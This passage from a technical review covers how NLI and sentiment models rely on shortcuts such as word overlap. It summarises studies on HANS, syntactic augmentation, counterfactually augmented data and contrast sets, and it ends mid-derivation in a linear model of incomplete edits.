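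Another possible explanation for the result with the edited hypotheses is that the challenge examples included no neutral pairs, while the standard test set does. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points on the whole test set but by only 0.9 points on the unedited versions of the entailment and contradiction pairs, so most of the loss was probably on neutral pairs. The lack of neutral pairs does not explain the result for the edited tables, where accuracy on the unedited entailment and contradiction pairs fell by 5.9 points.

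Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, returned to Adversarial SQuAD and tried to choose better fine-tuning examples. Their method uses training dynamics, the way a model's answer to each example changes during training. They trained a small ELECTRA model on the challenge set for five epochs and recorded its F1 score on each example. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 500 examples they call most ambiguous, those whose scores varied most.

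To test whether the model was only ignoring the last sentence, they also shuffled the sentences in each passage. They used TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, as a further test. The table shows F1 scores.

| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
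| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The ambiguous examples gave the best results on both challenge sets, even though there were fewer of them. But only about half of the gain remained after shuffling (7.0 points, compared with 12.4), so the model may still have relied partly on the distractor's position. Chen and Tanrikulu claim that their method does less damage to performance elsewhere, but in their own results it lowered scores on SQuAD and TriviaQA more than random examples did. They also don't say whether they kept the fine-tuning examples out of the challenge test. If the two overlapped, the scores on both challenge sets are too high, because shuffling keeps the same questions and distractors.

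### Choosing sample sizes and balancing labels

- **Start with about 100 examples and add more in steps, up to 1,000 or so.** Each larger set should contain the smaller ones, so that only the added examples differ. Measure both accuracies at every step.
- **Try several thousand examples before blaming the model.** BERT needed about 10,000 to do well on Rozen and colleagues' number comparisons, so a test that ended at 1,000 could have given the wrong diagnosis.
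- **Include every label, in roughly the same proportions as in the original data.** On a set like the antonym test, where every answer is "contradiction", a model can succeed by always giving that answer.
- **Check the labels separately for examples with and without each obvious cue.** The numerical set has exactly 2,532 pairs of each label, yet the position of "more than" or "less than" gives most of the answers away.
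- **Keep a second challenge set with different wording.** If the gap closes only on the first set, the model needs more varied examples, such as those that syntactic augmentation produces by rearranging training sentences.

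## Adding examples that break word-overlap heuristics

Adding training examples with full word overlap but no entailment can stop BERT from relying on overlap in the sentence patterns those examples contain. Two experiments tested whether the improvement extends to other patterns, one using examples that followed the HANS templates and the other using rearranged MNLI sentences.

### Training on the HANS templates

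McCoy and colleagues used the thirty HANS templates to generate 30,000 new examples, none of which appeared in the test. They added these to the MNLI training set, making it about 8% larger, and retrained their four models. The table shows the retrained models' accuracy on the HANS pairs where the heuristic is wrong (lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent, in that order), and accuracy on MNLI before and after retraining.

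| Model | HANS, heuristic wrong | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100 / 100 / 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| ESIM | 100 / 100 / 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 / 100 / 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 26 / 74 / 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |

BERT had scored 16%, 4% and 16% on these pairs before. The Decomposable Attention model probably learned the constituent cases because they depend on single words, such as "unless" or "because". It still failed most of the lexical overlap cases, which depend on word order.

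A perfect score could mean that BERT had learned only the thirty templates. To check this, McCoy and colleagues trained each model five more times, leaving out six templates each time (one entailed and one non-entailed per heuristic), and tested it on those six. The table shows some of the results for BERT.

| Withheld template | Correct label | MNLI only | MNLI plus other templates |
|---|---|---|---|
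| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" / "The lawyers advised the manager" | Entailed | 100% | 96% |
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" / "The senators ran" | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
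| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" / "The banker ran" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" / "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

The clearest success is on sentences with adverbs such as "probably" and "certainly". That training run included no such sentences with either label, so BERT must have already learned the difference between the two adverbs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on the other templates stopped BERT from treating every constituent of the premise as entailed, so its predictions then depended on the adverb.

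The perfect score on "unless" is misleading, since BERT also rejected nearly all the "because" pairs and no longer told the two apart. Its average over both templates fell from 75% to about 52%.

The 0% on entailed passives is an example of the shift to a new cue described earlier, because the added passives were all non-entailed. In the opposite run, which kept only entailed passives, BERT scored 0% on non-entailed passives. This is weaker evidence of such a shift, because BERT had already scored 0% on them without any added examples.

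When BERT trained on other templates, its average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the fifteen non-entailed templates but fell from 98% to 73% on the fifteen entailed ones. The combined average rose from 55% to 64%, far less than the rise to 100% on templates included in training. Each score comes from a single training run, and HANS scores can vary a lot between runs.

A test from outside HANS also gave mixed results. Its sentence pairs are comparisons that use exactly the same words. For example, "The cat is not nastier than the dog" does not entail "The dog is not nastier than the cat." HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Training on all thirty templates raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so BERT had not become more likely to reject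 every pair. McCoy and colleagues suspect that long sentences benefited less because most HANS sentences are short.

### Swapping subjects and objects in MNLI sentences

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used added examples to investigate why BERT fails on HANS in the first place. They compared two explanations:

- **Missed connection:** BERT learned the relevant grammar in pre-training, but MNLI has too few examples showing how grammar affects entailment. A small number of examples of one construction should then improve BERT's accuracy on others as well.
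- **Representational inadequacy:** BERT's pre-training did not give it the necessary grammatical information. It would then need many examples of each construction, and learning one would help little with the rest.

Both could be true, for different parts of grammar.

Their most effective method makes a new pair from a single MNLI sentence:

1. Find a hypothesis with a subject and an object that are both full noun phrases, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos". The method leaves out pronouns and the verbs "be" and "have".
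2. Discard the original premise and use this sentence as the new premise.
3. Swap the subject and object to make the new hypothesis, and adjust the verb if necessary: "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".
4. Label the pair neutral, which counts as non-entailment on HANS.

Some of the results are unnatural, such as the swap that turned "The carriage made a lot of noise" into "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some labels are also doubtful, because if the buyer met the seller, the seller probably met the buyer.

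Min and colleagues made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 examples, the largest of which is about 0.3% the size of the MNLI training set. They also tried keeping the original premise, turning active sentences into passives, combining swaps with passives, and randomly shuffling the words of both sentences. The table shows average accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic is wrong.

| Added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
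|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Same swap, original premise kept | 7% | 40% | 44% |
| Active sentences made passive | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| Swaps and passives combined | 32% | 64% | 71% |
| Words shuffled, random labels | 26% | 19% | 35% |

Without added examples, the average was 28% across the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had trained. The swap results are averages of 15 runs per set size, and the others are averages of five. None of the methods reduced accuracy on MNLI, which stayed at 84%.

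Keeping the original premise probably helped less because it often uses different words from the hypothesis. Training on such a pair does little to reduce BERT's reliance on overlap. Shuffling did not produce a significant improvement, so training BERT to treat scrambled sentences as supporting no conclusion was not enough.

### How far the improvement spread

The next table shows how the swapped examples affected accuracy on individual constructions. All of the added examples contained the same swap.

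| HANS pairs | Correct label | No added examples | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not entailed | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases | Not entailed | 41% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses | Not entailed | 33% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives | Not entailed | 1% | 29% | 13% |
| Passives | Entailed | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| All subsequence pairs | Not entailed | 5% | 25% | 23% |
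| All subsequence pairs | Entailed | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| All constituent pairs | Not entailed | 13% | 23% | 18% |
| All constituent pairs | Entailed | 99% | 97% | 97% |

The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses support the missed connection hypothesis. A relative-clause pair such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists" has a different structure from any simple swap and different vocabulary from the MNLI sentences.

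On subsequence pairs, adding 1,215 examples mostly made BERT answer "not entailed" more often, rather than making it better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Accuracy rose by 18 points where the heuristic is wrong but fell by 14 points where it is right, so the average over both labels rose only from 52% to 54%. For passives, the average fell from about 50% to 40%.

Some of the pattern also fits a simpler rule than grammar, which is to answer "not entailed" whenever the hypothesis puts the premise's words in a different order. Four of the five non-entailed overlap constructions in HANS reorder the words, and accuracy on all four rose sharply. The fifth, the passive, keeps the words in order, and BERT still got 87% of these examples wrong. For instance, "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers".

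The results on entailed pairs also suggest this rule. Passives and relative clauses reorder the words, as in the pair "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" and "The judges saw the athlete". Accuracy fell by 33 points on passives and 22 points on relative clauses, compared with 10 to 17 points on the three overlap constructions that keep the order. But the rule cannot explain everything, because BERT still got most of the entailed reorderings right. It also improved from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where the order doesn't change.

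Min and colleagues suggest that passives may be a case of representational inadequacy, meaning that BERT lacks the information needed to handle them. With 1,215 passive examples added to its training data, BERT scored 1% on non-entailed passives in HANS. However, the added examples paired an active premise with a passive hypothesis, while HANS does the reverse. BERT scored 100% after McCoy and colleagues trained it on passive templates with both labels, so it can learn the HANS version. But that training used far more examples, so the result doesn't show whether BERT already had the necessary information.

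Newer models may have a similar gap between extracting grammatical information and using it. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo et al., 2025) studied four large language models. Some attention heads, which pass information between words, reliably captured who did what to whom. But this information influenced the models' overall representations of sentences less than it does in humans.

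### Choosing what to add

The added examples should cover several constructions and include both labels for each. Swapped sentences alone always have the label "not entailed", so they can teach a model to reject any reordering. A small set built around one event avoids this:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Order of the two people | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor paid the judge | The judge paid the actor | Reversed | Not entailed |
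| The actor paid the judge on Monday | The actor paid the judge | Same | Entailed |
| The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | Reversed | Entailed |
| The judge was paid by the actor | The judge paid the actor | Same | Not entailed |

Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, so a model cannot predict the label from overlap. It also cannot use the order of the people or the presence of a passive, because each occurs once with each label. It has to combine word order with the form of the verb to determine who paid whom. A real set would need other verbs and sentence types so that "on Monday" does not become another cue.

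Results from Min and colleagues give some support for balancing the labels. Their combined set of swaps and passives included entailed examples. At 405 examples, accuracy on entailed overlap pairs was 92% with this set, compared with 77% with swaps alone, but accuracy on non-entailed pairs was lower, at 64% compared with 71%. Overall accuracy on HANS was slightly higher, at 65% compared with 63%.

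The set does not have to be large. With 101 swapped examples, BERT scored 53% on the swapped pairs in HANS, and with 405 it scored 100%. Tripling that number did not consistently improve accuracy on other constructions. Once a model has mastered a construction, a different construction or a longer sentence will probably help more than another example of the same kind.

To test whether the fix generalizes to new constructions, the developer should leave some constructions out of training. If the test includes relative clauses, for example, the developer should add no examples with relative clauses, whether they are labeled entailment or non-entailment. The developer should again report accuracy separately for each label.

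### HANS scores of large language models

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight chat models on HANS using instructions alone, without fine-tuning them on MNLI. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models, again in the order lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent.

| Model | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 95.8 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 73.5 / 80.0 |
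| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 88.6 / 77.9 | 97.7 / 48.6 / 47.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 / 57.9 / 48.8 | 96.2 / 73.9 / 75.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 66.9 / 61.6 / 77.8 | 40.7 / 53.8 / 34.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 99.0 / 99.7 / 95.9 | 42.2 / 6.0 / 0.8 |

GPT-4 did very well on the misleading lexical overlap pairs but got about a quarter of the misleading subsequence pairs wrong. Mistral 7B scored about as well as GPT-4 on the misleading pairs but rejected about half of the true entailments. Llama 2 Chat 13B's scores on the subsequence and constituent pairs were similar to those of BERT after training on MNLI.

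Adding three worked examples from MNLI to the prompt made some models much less accurate on misleading pairs. Llama 2 Chat 70B's accuracy fell to between 1.6% and 3.6% on these pairs and was almost 100% on the others, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 58%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the misleading lexical overlap pairs dropped from 84% to 39%, but GPT-4 was much less affected. The choice of the three examples may also have affected the results.

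Examples in the prompt had helped in earlier tests. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS without examples, close to guessing, and 73.2% with several. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which have had no instruction training, also did poorly without examples and much better with them. HANS scores still distinguished the larger models from the smaller ones. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no HANS text in their own pre-training data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores of the models they trained on that data.

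Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models on HANS and on tasks that require rearranging sentences. Training data and supervision explained more of the differences between models than size did, and models trained on code generalised better. On the rearrangement tasks, asking for intermediate reasoning often improved accuracy on familiar sentence types without improving it on new ones.

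*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, without examples in the prompt, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. When the prompt also included a graph of each sentence's meaning, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The graphs made small differences between sentences more prominent, so GPT-4o answered "no" more often. This raises the HANS score even if the model understands the sentences no better, because the typical error on HANS is wrongly accepting a hypothesis.

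Developers rarely publish NLI scores for new models, so GPT-4o's 82% may well understate what the leading models of 2026 can do. HANS remains difficult for smaller models that researchers fine-tune themselves. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training (2026)* reports that Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailed HANS pairs. A training method that adds general guidance about the task raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, which is still no better than guessing. BERT's results on HANS also still vary with the training method. In *UNMASK*, its average accuracy on the misleading lexical overlap pairs ranges from about 10% with ordinary training to 54% with a changed loss.

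## Writing counterfactual pairs by hand

A program can swap the subject and object of a sentence, but no simple rule turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one. A person can do this with a counterfactual edit, a small change to an existing example that gives it a different label and leaves the rest of the text as it was. Researchers call the originals and their edited versions together counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

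### The editing protocol

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to revise IMDb film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. The workers had to make the text fit a new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

| Task | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Film review | "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", 3 stars out of 10 (negative) | "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie", 8 stars out of 10 (positive) |
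| NLI, new hypothesis | "Students are inside of a lecture hall" / "Students are indoors" (entailment) | Same premise / "Students are on the soccer field" (contradiction) |
| NLI, new premise | "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" / "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" (entailment) | "An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" / same hypothesis (neutral) |

Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one revision per review. The training set has 1,707 original reviews and 1,707 revisions.

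For NLI, workers wrote four revisions of each seed pair. For each of the other two labels, they changed the hypothesis in one revision and the premise in another. Three other workers then checked every label. This left about 1,700 seeds and 6,664 revisions, for a total of about 8,300 training examples. Each revision took roughly four or five minutes and cost $0.65, plus $0.15 for each check. The whole study cost $10,778.

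When two workers edited the same review, the words they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. Each pair therefore shows only one of many ways to change the label, which limits what a model can learn from it.

### Why pairing removes a cue

Suppose 100 original reviews contain the word "horror", and 70 of them are negative. If workers leave the word in place, each review produces one with the opposite label that also contains "horror". The invented counts below show what happens to this word and to "awful", which workers usually have to change.

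| Word | Originals (positive / negative) | Revisions (positive / negative) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Horror", always kept | 30 / 70 | 70 / 30 | 100 / 100 |
| "Horror", deleted from 14 negative reviews | 30 / 70 | 56 / 30 | 86 / 100 |
| "Awful" | 5 / 95 | 5 / 65 | 10 / 160 |

In the first row, "horror" no longer predicts the label. "Awful" still does, because workers delete it when making a review positive and add it when making one negative. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a spurious feature is identical in both versions of a text, so a classifier that uses only that feature gives both the same answer and gets one wrong.

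Collecting more ordinary data does not have this effect. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) model biased data collection as people discarding a fraction r of the examples where a word occurs with an unexpected label. If the word originally occurred equally often with each of two labels, it now has the expected label in 1/(2 − r) of the remaining examples that contain it. With r = 0.5, that share is 67%, however many examples people collect.

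They also provide a test that developers can run on every word before and after adding pairs:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is how often the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. For "horror" and the negative label, z is 4 in the originals, 0 in the first combined set and about 1 in the second. A developer who tests thousands of words needs a high threshold, because some will have a large z by chance.

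The real data followed this pattern. Linear classifiers trained on only the original or only the revised reviews gave large weights to "horror" and "romantic", but those trained on both did not. On NLI, a recurrent network given only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on original pairs after training on 8,300 ordinary examples. After training on the same number of examples from the paired set, it scored 44.0%, still above the 34.7% from always choosing the most common label.

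### Results on originals and revisions

The next table shows accuracy on original and revised test reviews, in that order. The SVM (support vector machine) is a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts.

| Training reviews | SVM | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
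| Both (3,414) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and the revisions | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

When trained only on original reviews, the SVM did no better than guessing on revised ones, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. BERT lost only about five points, perhaps because its pre-training included text in which the cues fail. Models trained on originals and revisions together did well on both. On the original reviews, the SVM and BERT scored less than two points lower than they did after training on an equally large set of originals alone.

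The high scores on revisions are not strong evidence of robustness, because the training and test revisions come from the same editing process. BERT distinguished original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, so it might have learned different rules for each.

Tests on other sources are more informative. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews after training on 3,400 paired reviews and 80.0% after training on 3,400 original reviews. The scores were 82.9% and 79.3% on Twitter, and 89.4% and 85.3% on Yelp.

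On NLI, BERT's failures were much clearer:

| Training examples | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 6,700 revisions | 64.7% | 64.6% | 67.8% |
| 8,300 originals and revisions | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Revised premises are harder because the old hypothesis stays but its label changes, so any cue in it now points to the wrong answer. A revised hypothesis contains new wording, which may have the usual cues for its new label. After training on all of SNLI, the hypothesis-only network scored 53.2% on revised hypotheses but only 15.4% on revised premises. Training on the large ordinary dataset worked better than training on the pairs for revised hypotheses, so the pairs had a clear advantage only where the hypothesis cues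 failed.

### A causal explanation and its test

A follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, uses a simple linear model to explain why pairs might help. Suppose a hidden factor z, such as a film's budget, affects both the opinion in a review, x₁, and the genre, x₂. The label y depends only on the opinion:

x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃,

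where z and the u terms are independent, with variance 1. A regression of y on x₁ and x₂ gives the opinion a weight of 1 and the genre a weight of 0.

A real classifier measures the opinion imperfectly. If this adds noise with variance s to x₁, the weights become

3/(3 + 2s) for opinion and s/(3 + 2s) for genre.

With s = 1, the weights on opinion and genre are 0.6 and 0.2, and with s = 3, they are equal. The classifier uses the genre to make up for what it misses in the opinion. When an editor changes the opinion but not the genre, this removes the link through z, and the weight on genre returns to zero even if the noise remains.

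One can also treat the label as the cause, with the reviewer's sentiment determining the words. The editor then writes the review that would have existed had the sentiment been reversed. Pairing the reviews also breaks the link between sentiment and genre here. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that real text is far messier than either causal model.

If the account is right, putting random words in place of those that workers edited in the training text should hurt accuracy, especially on other sources. Doing the same to the unedited words should make the classifier rely less on shortcuts, and so do relatively better on other sources. For NLI, the experiment used words that people had highlighted as the reason for the label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all words of each kind.

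| Model and test set | Edited or highlighted words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, IMDb | −11 | −10 |
| SVM, Yelp | −28.7 | +1.5 |
| BERT, IMDb | −18.4 | −16.1 |
| BERT, Yelp | −31.4 | −13.6 |
| BERT, SNLI | −19.7 | −6.2 |
| BERT, MNLI | −22.3 | −4.8 |

The first prediction held throughout. Noise in the other words hurt accuracy less on Yelp and MNLI than on the original source, but it improved accuracy only for the SVM on Yelp. BERT became less accurate on both Yelp and MNLI.

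The NLI comparison also favours the theory for an unrelated reason. The researchers used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these pairs had more highlighted words than unhighlighted ones. Replacing all the highlighted words therefore often destroyed more of the text than replacing the unhighlighted ones.

### Comparisons at equal size

Each revision adds an example, so a fair test compares training on pairs with training on the same number of ordinary examples. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) ran this test with BERT on three tasks, replacing part of the original data with revisions. The table shows macro F1 scores on a 0-to-1 scale.

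| Task | Same source: originals | Same source: with revisions | New source: originals | New source: with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training on the revisions lowered scores on the familiar source and raised them on the new one. For sexism, changing gender words, such as replacing "females" with "AI" in a sexist remark, helped more than general edits like adding a negation.

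The result was different for NLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 paired examples, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 seeds alone. They trained on each set 20 times with varying settings and compared median accuracy on MNLI. The paired data led to higher accuracy than the seeds but no higher than the ordinary data.

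On most of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues, training on the paired and ordinary data also gave similar results. On the negation test, training on the paired data gave worse results than even training on the seeds alone, so adding 6,600 revisions made the model less robust. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The original edits offer some support, since "no" is among the ten words that workers most often inserted when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction. But earlier models tended to answer "neutral" on this test, so the explanation remains uncertain without a count of RoBERTa's errors by label.

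The pairs also did not visibly reduce reliance on word overlap. Accuracy on HANS-style examples stayed below 3%, presumably counting only the pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer. Workers were not asked to write contradictions or neutral pairs with full overlap, so there was little reason to expect their edits to remove that cue.

Another drawback is that a revised text gives the model less new language to learn from than an ordinary example, because it repeats most of the original text. The paired NLI data contains about 70% as many distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences as ordinary data of the same size (for four words, 42,500 compared with 60,200).

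Pairs may have helped on sentiment but not on NLI partly because of the choice of test sets. A model that relies on film genres does worse on Amazon reviews, because genre is of little use in judging the quality of a kitchen appliance. SNLI and MNLI share crowdworkers' writing habits, so many of the same cues work on both. Kaushik and colleagues similarly note that a shortcut learned from either book reviews or audiobook reviews may remain useful on the other.

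### Comparisons at equal cost

An edit can still be worthwhile if it costs less than a new example. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) tested this in *More Bang for Your Buck* with BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers edited about 4,000 questions, usually to reverse the answer, and produced 17,000 questions in total.

If a new question costs 1 unit, an edit costs r units and each cluster contains c questions including the original, then C clusters cost

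b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C.

A developer with the budget for 1,500 new questions could instead buy clusters of four, each made up of one new question and three edits of it. If an edit costs a third as much as a new question, the budget covers 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions. If an edit costs the same as a new question, it covers 375 clusters, or 1,500 questions.

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one would cost $0.60. At those prices, the clusters improved RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10% on expert edits of BoolQ and by about 5% on questions from another dataset. The clusters gave better results as long as an edited question cost no more than about 0.6 times as much as a new one. When edited and new questions cost the same, the results were roughly equal, so much of the advantage came from being able to buy more questions.

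Huang and colleagues assume that editing an NLI pair takes about as long as writing one, which would put the ratio near 1. For film reviews with star ratings, new labeled examples are almost free, so the ratio is far above 1. These results suggest the following rule:

- If an edit costs at most about 60% as much as a new example, buy pairs.
- If it costs about the same, prefer new examples from varied sources, unless a small trial of equal size shows that pairs do better on text from another source. Such trials favoured pairs for sentiment, sexism and hate speech, but not for NLI.
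- If there are few source texts, as in a language with little data or a product with few users, write several edits of each. With 1,000 BoolQ clusters, accuracy rose with every edit added per cluster, up to the maximum of four questions.
- Keep the ordinary data. On IMDb, adding 1,707 revisions to 19,000 originals raised BERT's accuracy on revisions by 5.6 points and left its accuracy on originals unchanged.

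Language models can now write the edits, which lowers the price but makes checking the labels more important.

### Contrast sets

Pairs are also useful for testing, and a few hundred can be enough. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well to make small edits to its test examples, usually changing the correct answer. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set. The researchers worked without checking a model's answers, so the edits would not target one model's weaknesses.

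The main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers the original and every edited version correctly. A model that ignores the edited words fails every set in which an edit changes the answer, even if it answers the original correctly. The table shows results for five of the ten datasets, using each dataset's own measure of accuracy.

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
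|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, arguments for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, questions about numbers and events | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last test concerns phrases such as "demanded talks with local US commanders" and "demanded talks with great urgency". "With" belongs to "talks" in the first phrase and to "demanded" in the second. The parser has only two reasonable choices, so a consistency of 17.3% means that it rarely changed its answer when the end of the phrase changed.

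The edited examples were not much harder for people. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On Quoref, a reading test about pronouns and names, their scores fell more, from 95.2% to 88.4%.

Most edits took one to three minutes each, which adds up to 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, but edits to sentence structure took around 15 minutes each. Huang and colleagues also see value in using counterfactual pairs for testing, although their results from training on them were negative.

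Gardner and colleagues stress that test pairs can reveal a model's faults but cannot show that it has none, because no set contains every possible edit. They also advise against training on pairs produced in the same way as the test pairs, since a model could score well just by learning the editors' habits.

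## Why counterfactual pairs miss edits they do not contain

Pairing a text with its edited version stops a model from relying on anything the two have in common. For example, the word "horror" is useless as a cue when it appears in both versions of a film review. But an editor usually has to change only one thing to change the label, so other words that also matter stay in both versions and look just as useless.

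*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from NLI. The premise mentions a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" would turn the entailment into a contradiction. A word-counting classifier trained only on the original and the verb edit would give weight to the two verbs and nothing else, so it would miss a changed number. A model trained on ordinary examples might learn to check numbers.

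### A linear model of editing

Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear classifier. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust features x_r and the spurious features x_s both follow it:

x_r = yμ_r + noise, x_s = yμ_s + noise.

Least-squares regression gives weight to both kinds of feature because nothing in the original training data distinguishes them. The relation between x_s and the label changes only at test time, so an ideal classifier would give x_s a weight of zero.

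An edit adds a vector to the example and reverses the label. The best edit shifts the robust features x_r by −2yμ_r, which moves their average to that of the opposite class, and leaves the spurious features x_s unchanged. Each value of x_s then occurs once with each label, so x_s no longer correlates with the label, while x_r still does. Regression on the originals and edits together gives exactly the ideal classifier, even though the editor does not need to identify the spurious features.

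This result requires editors to change all the robust features. If they change only x_r1 (the verbs) and leave x_r2 (the numbers) unchanged, each value of x_r2 also occurs once with each label. The regression then gives x_r2 no weight, just as it gives x_s none.

### When incomplete edits are worse than none

Proposition 1 in the paper compares the harm from relying on a spurious feature with the harm from ignoring a robust one. It assumes unlimited data, noise with variance 1, and vectors μ_r and μ_s of length 1. At test time, x_s is unrelated to the label. Let a = ‖μ_r1‖², the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. The weights are then:

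| Classifier | Edited robust features | Unedited robust features | Spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | μ_r1/2 | μ_r2/2 | 0 |
| Trained on originals | μ_r1/3 | μ_r2/3 | μ_s/3 |
| Trained with incomplete edits | μ_r1/(1 + a) | 0 | 0 |

The error is the average squared difference between a classifier's output and the ideal one's. For training on originals, it is 1/6. For incomplete edits, Joshi and He obtain

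1/2 + a/(1 + a) − a,

which is more than 1/6 when 3a² − a − 1 < 0, or a < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767. By their calculation, edits that cover less than about three quarters of the robust signal are worse than no edits.

That threshold is too high, because the proof treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated at test time. In the model, both follow the label, so they correlate with each other. Including the missing term changes the error to

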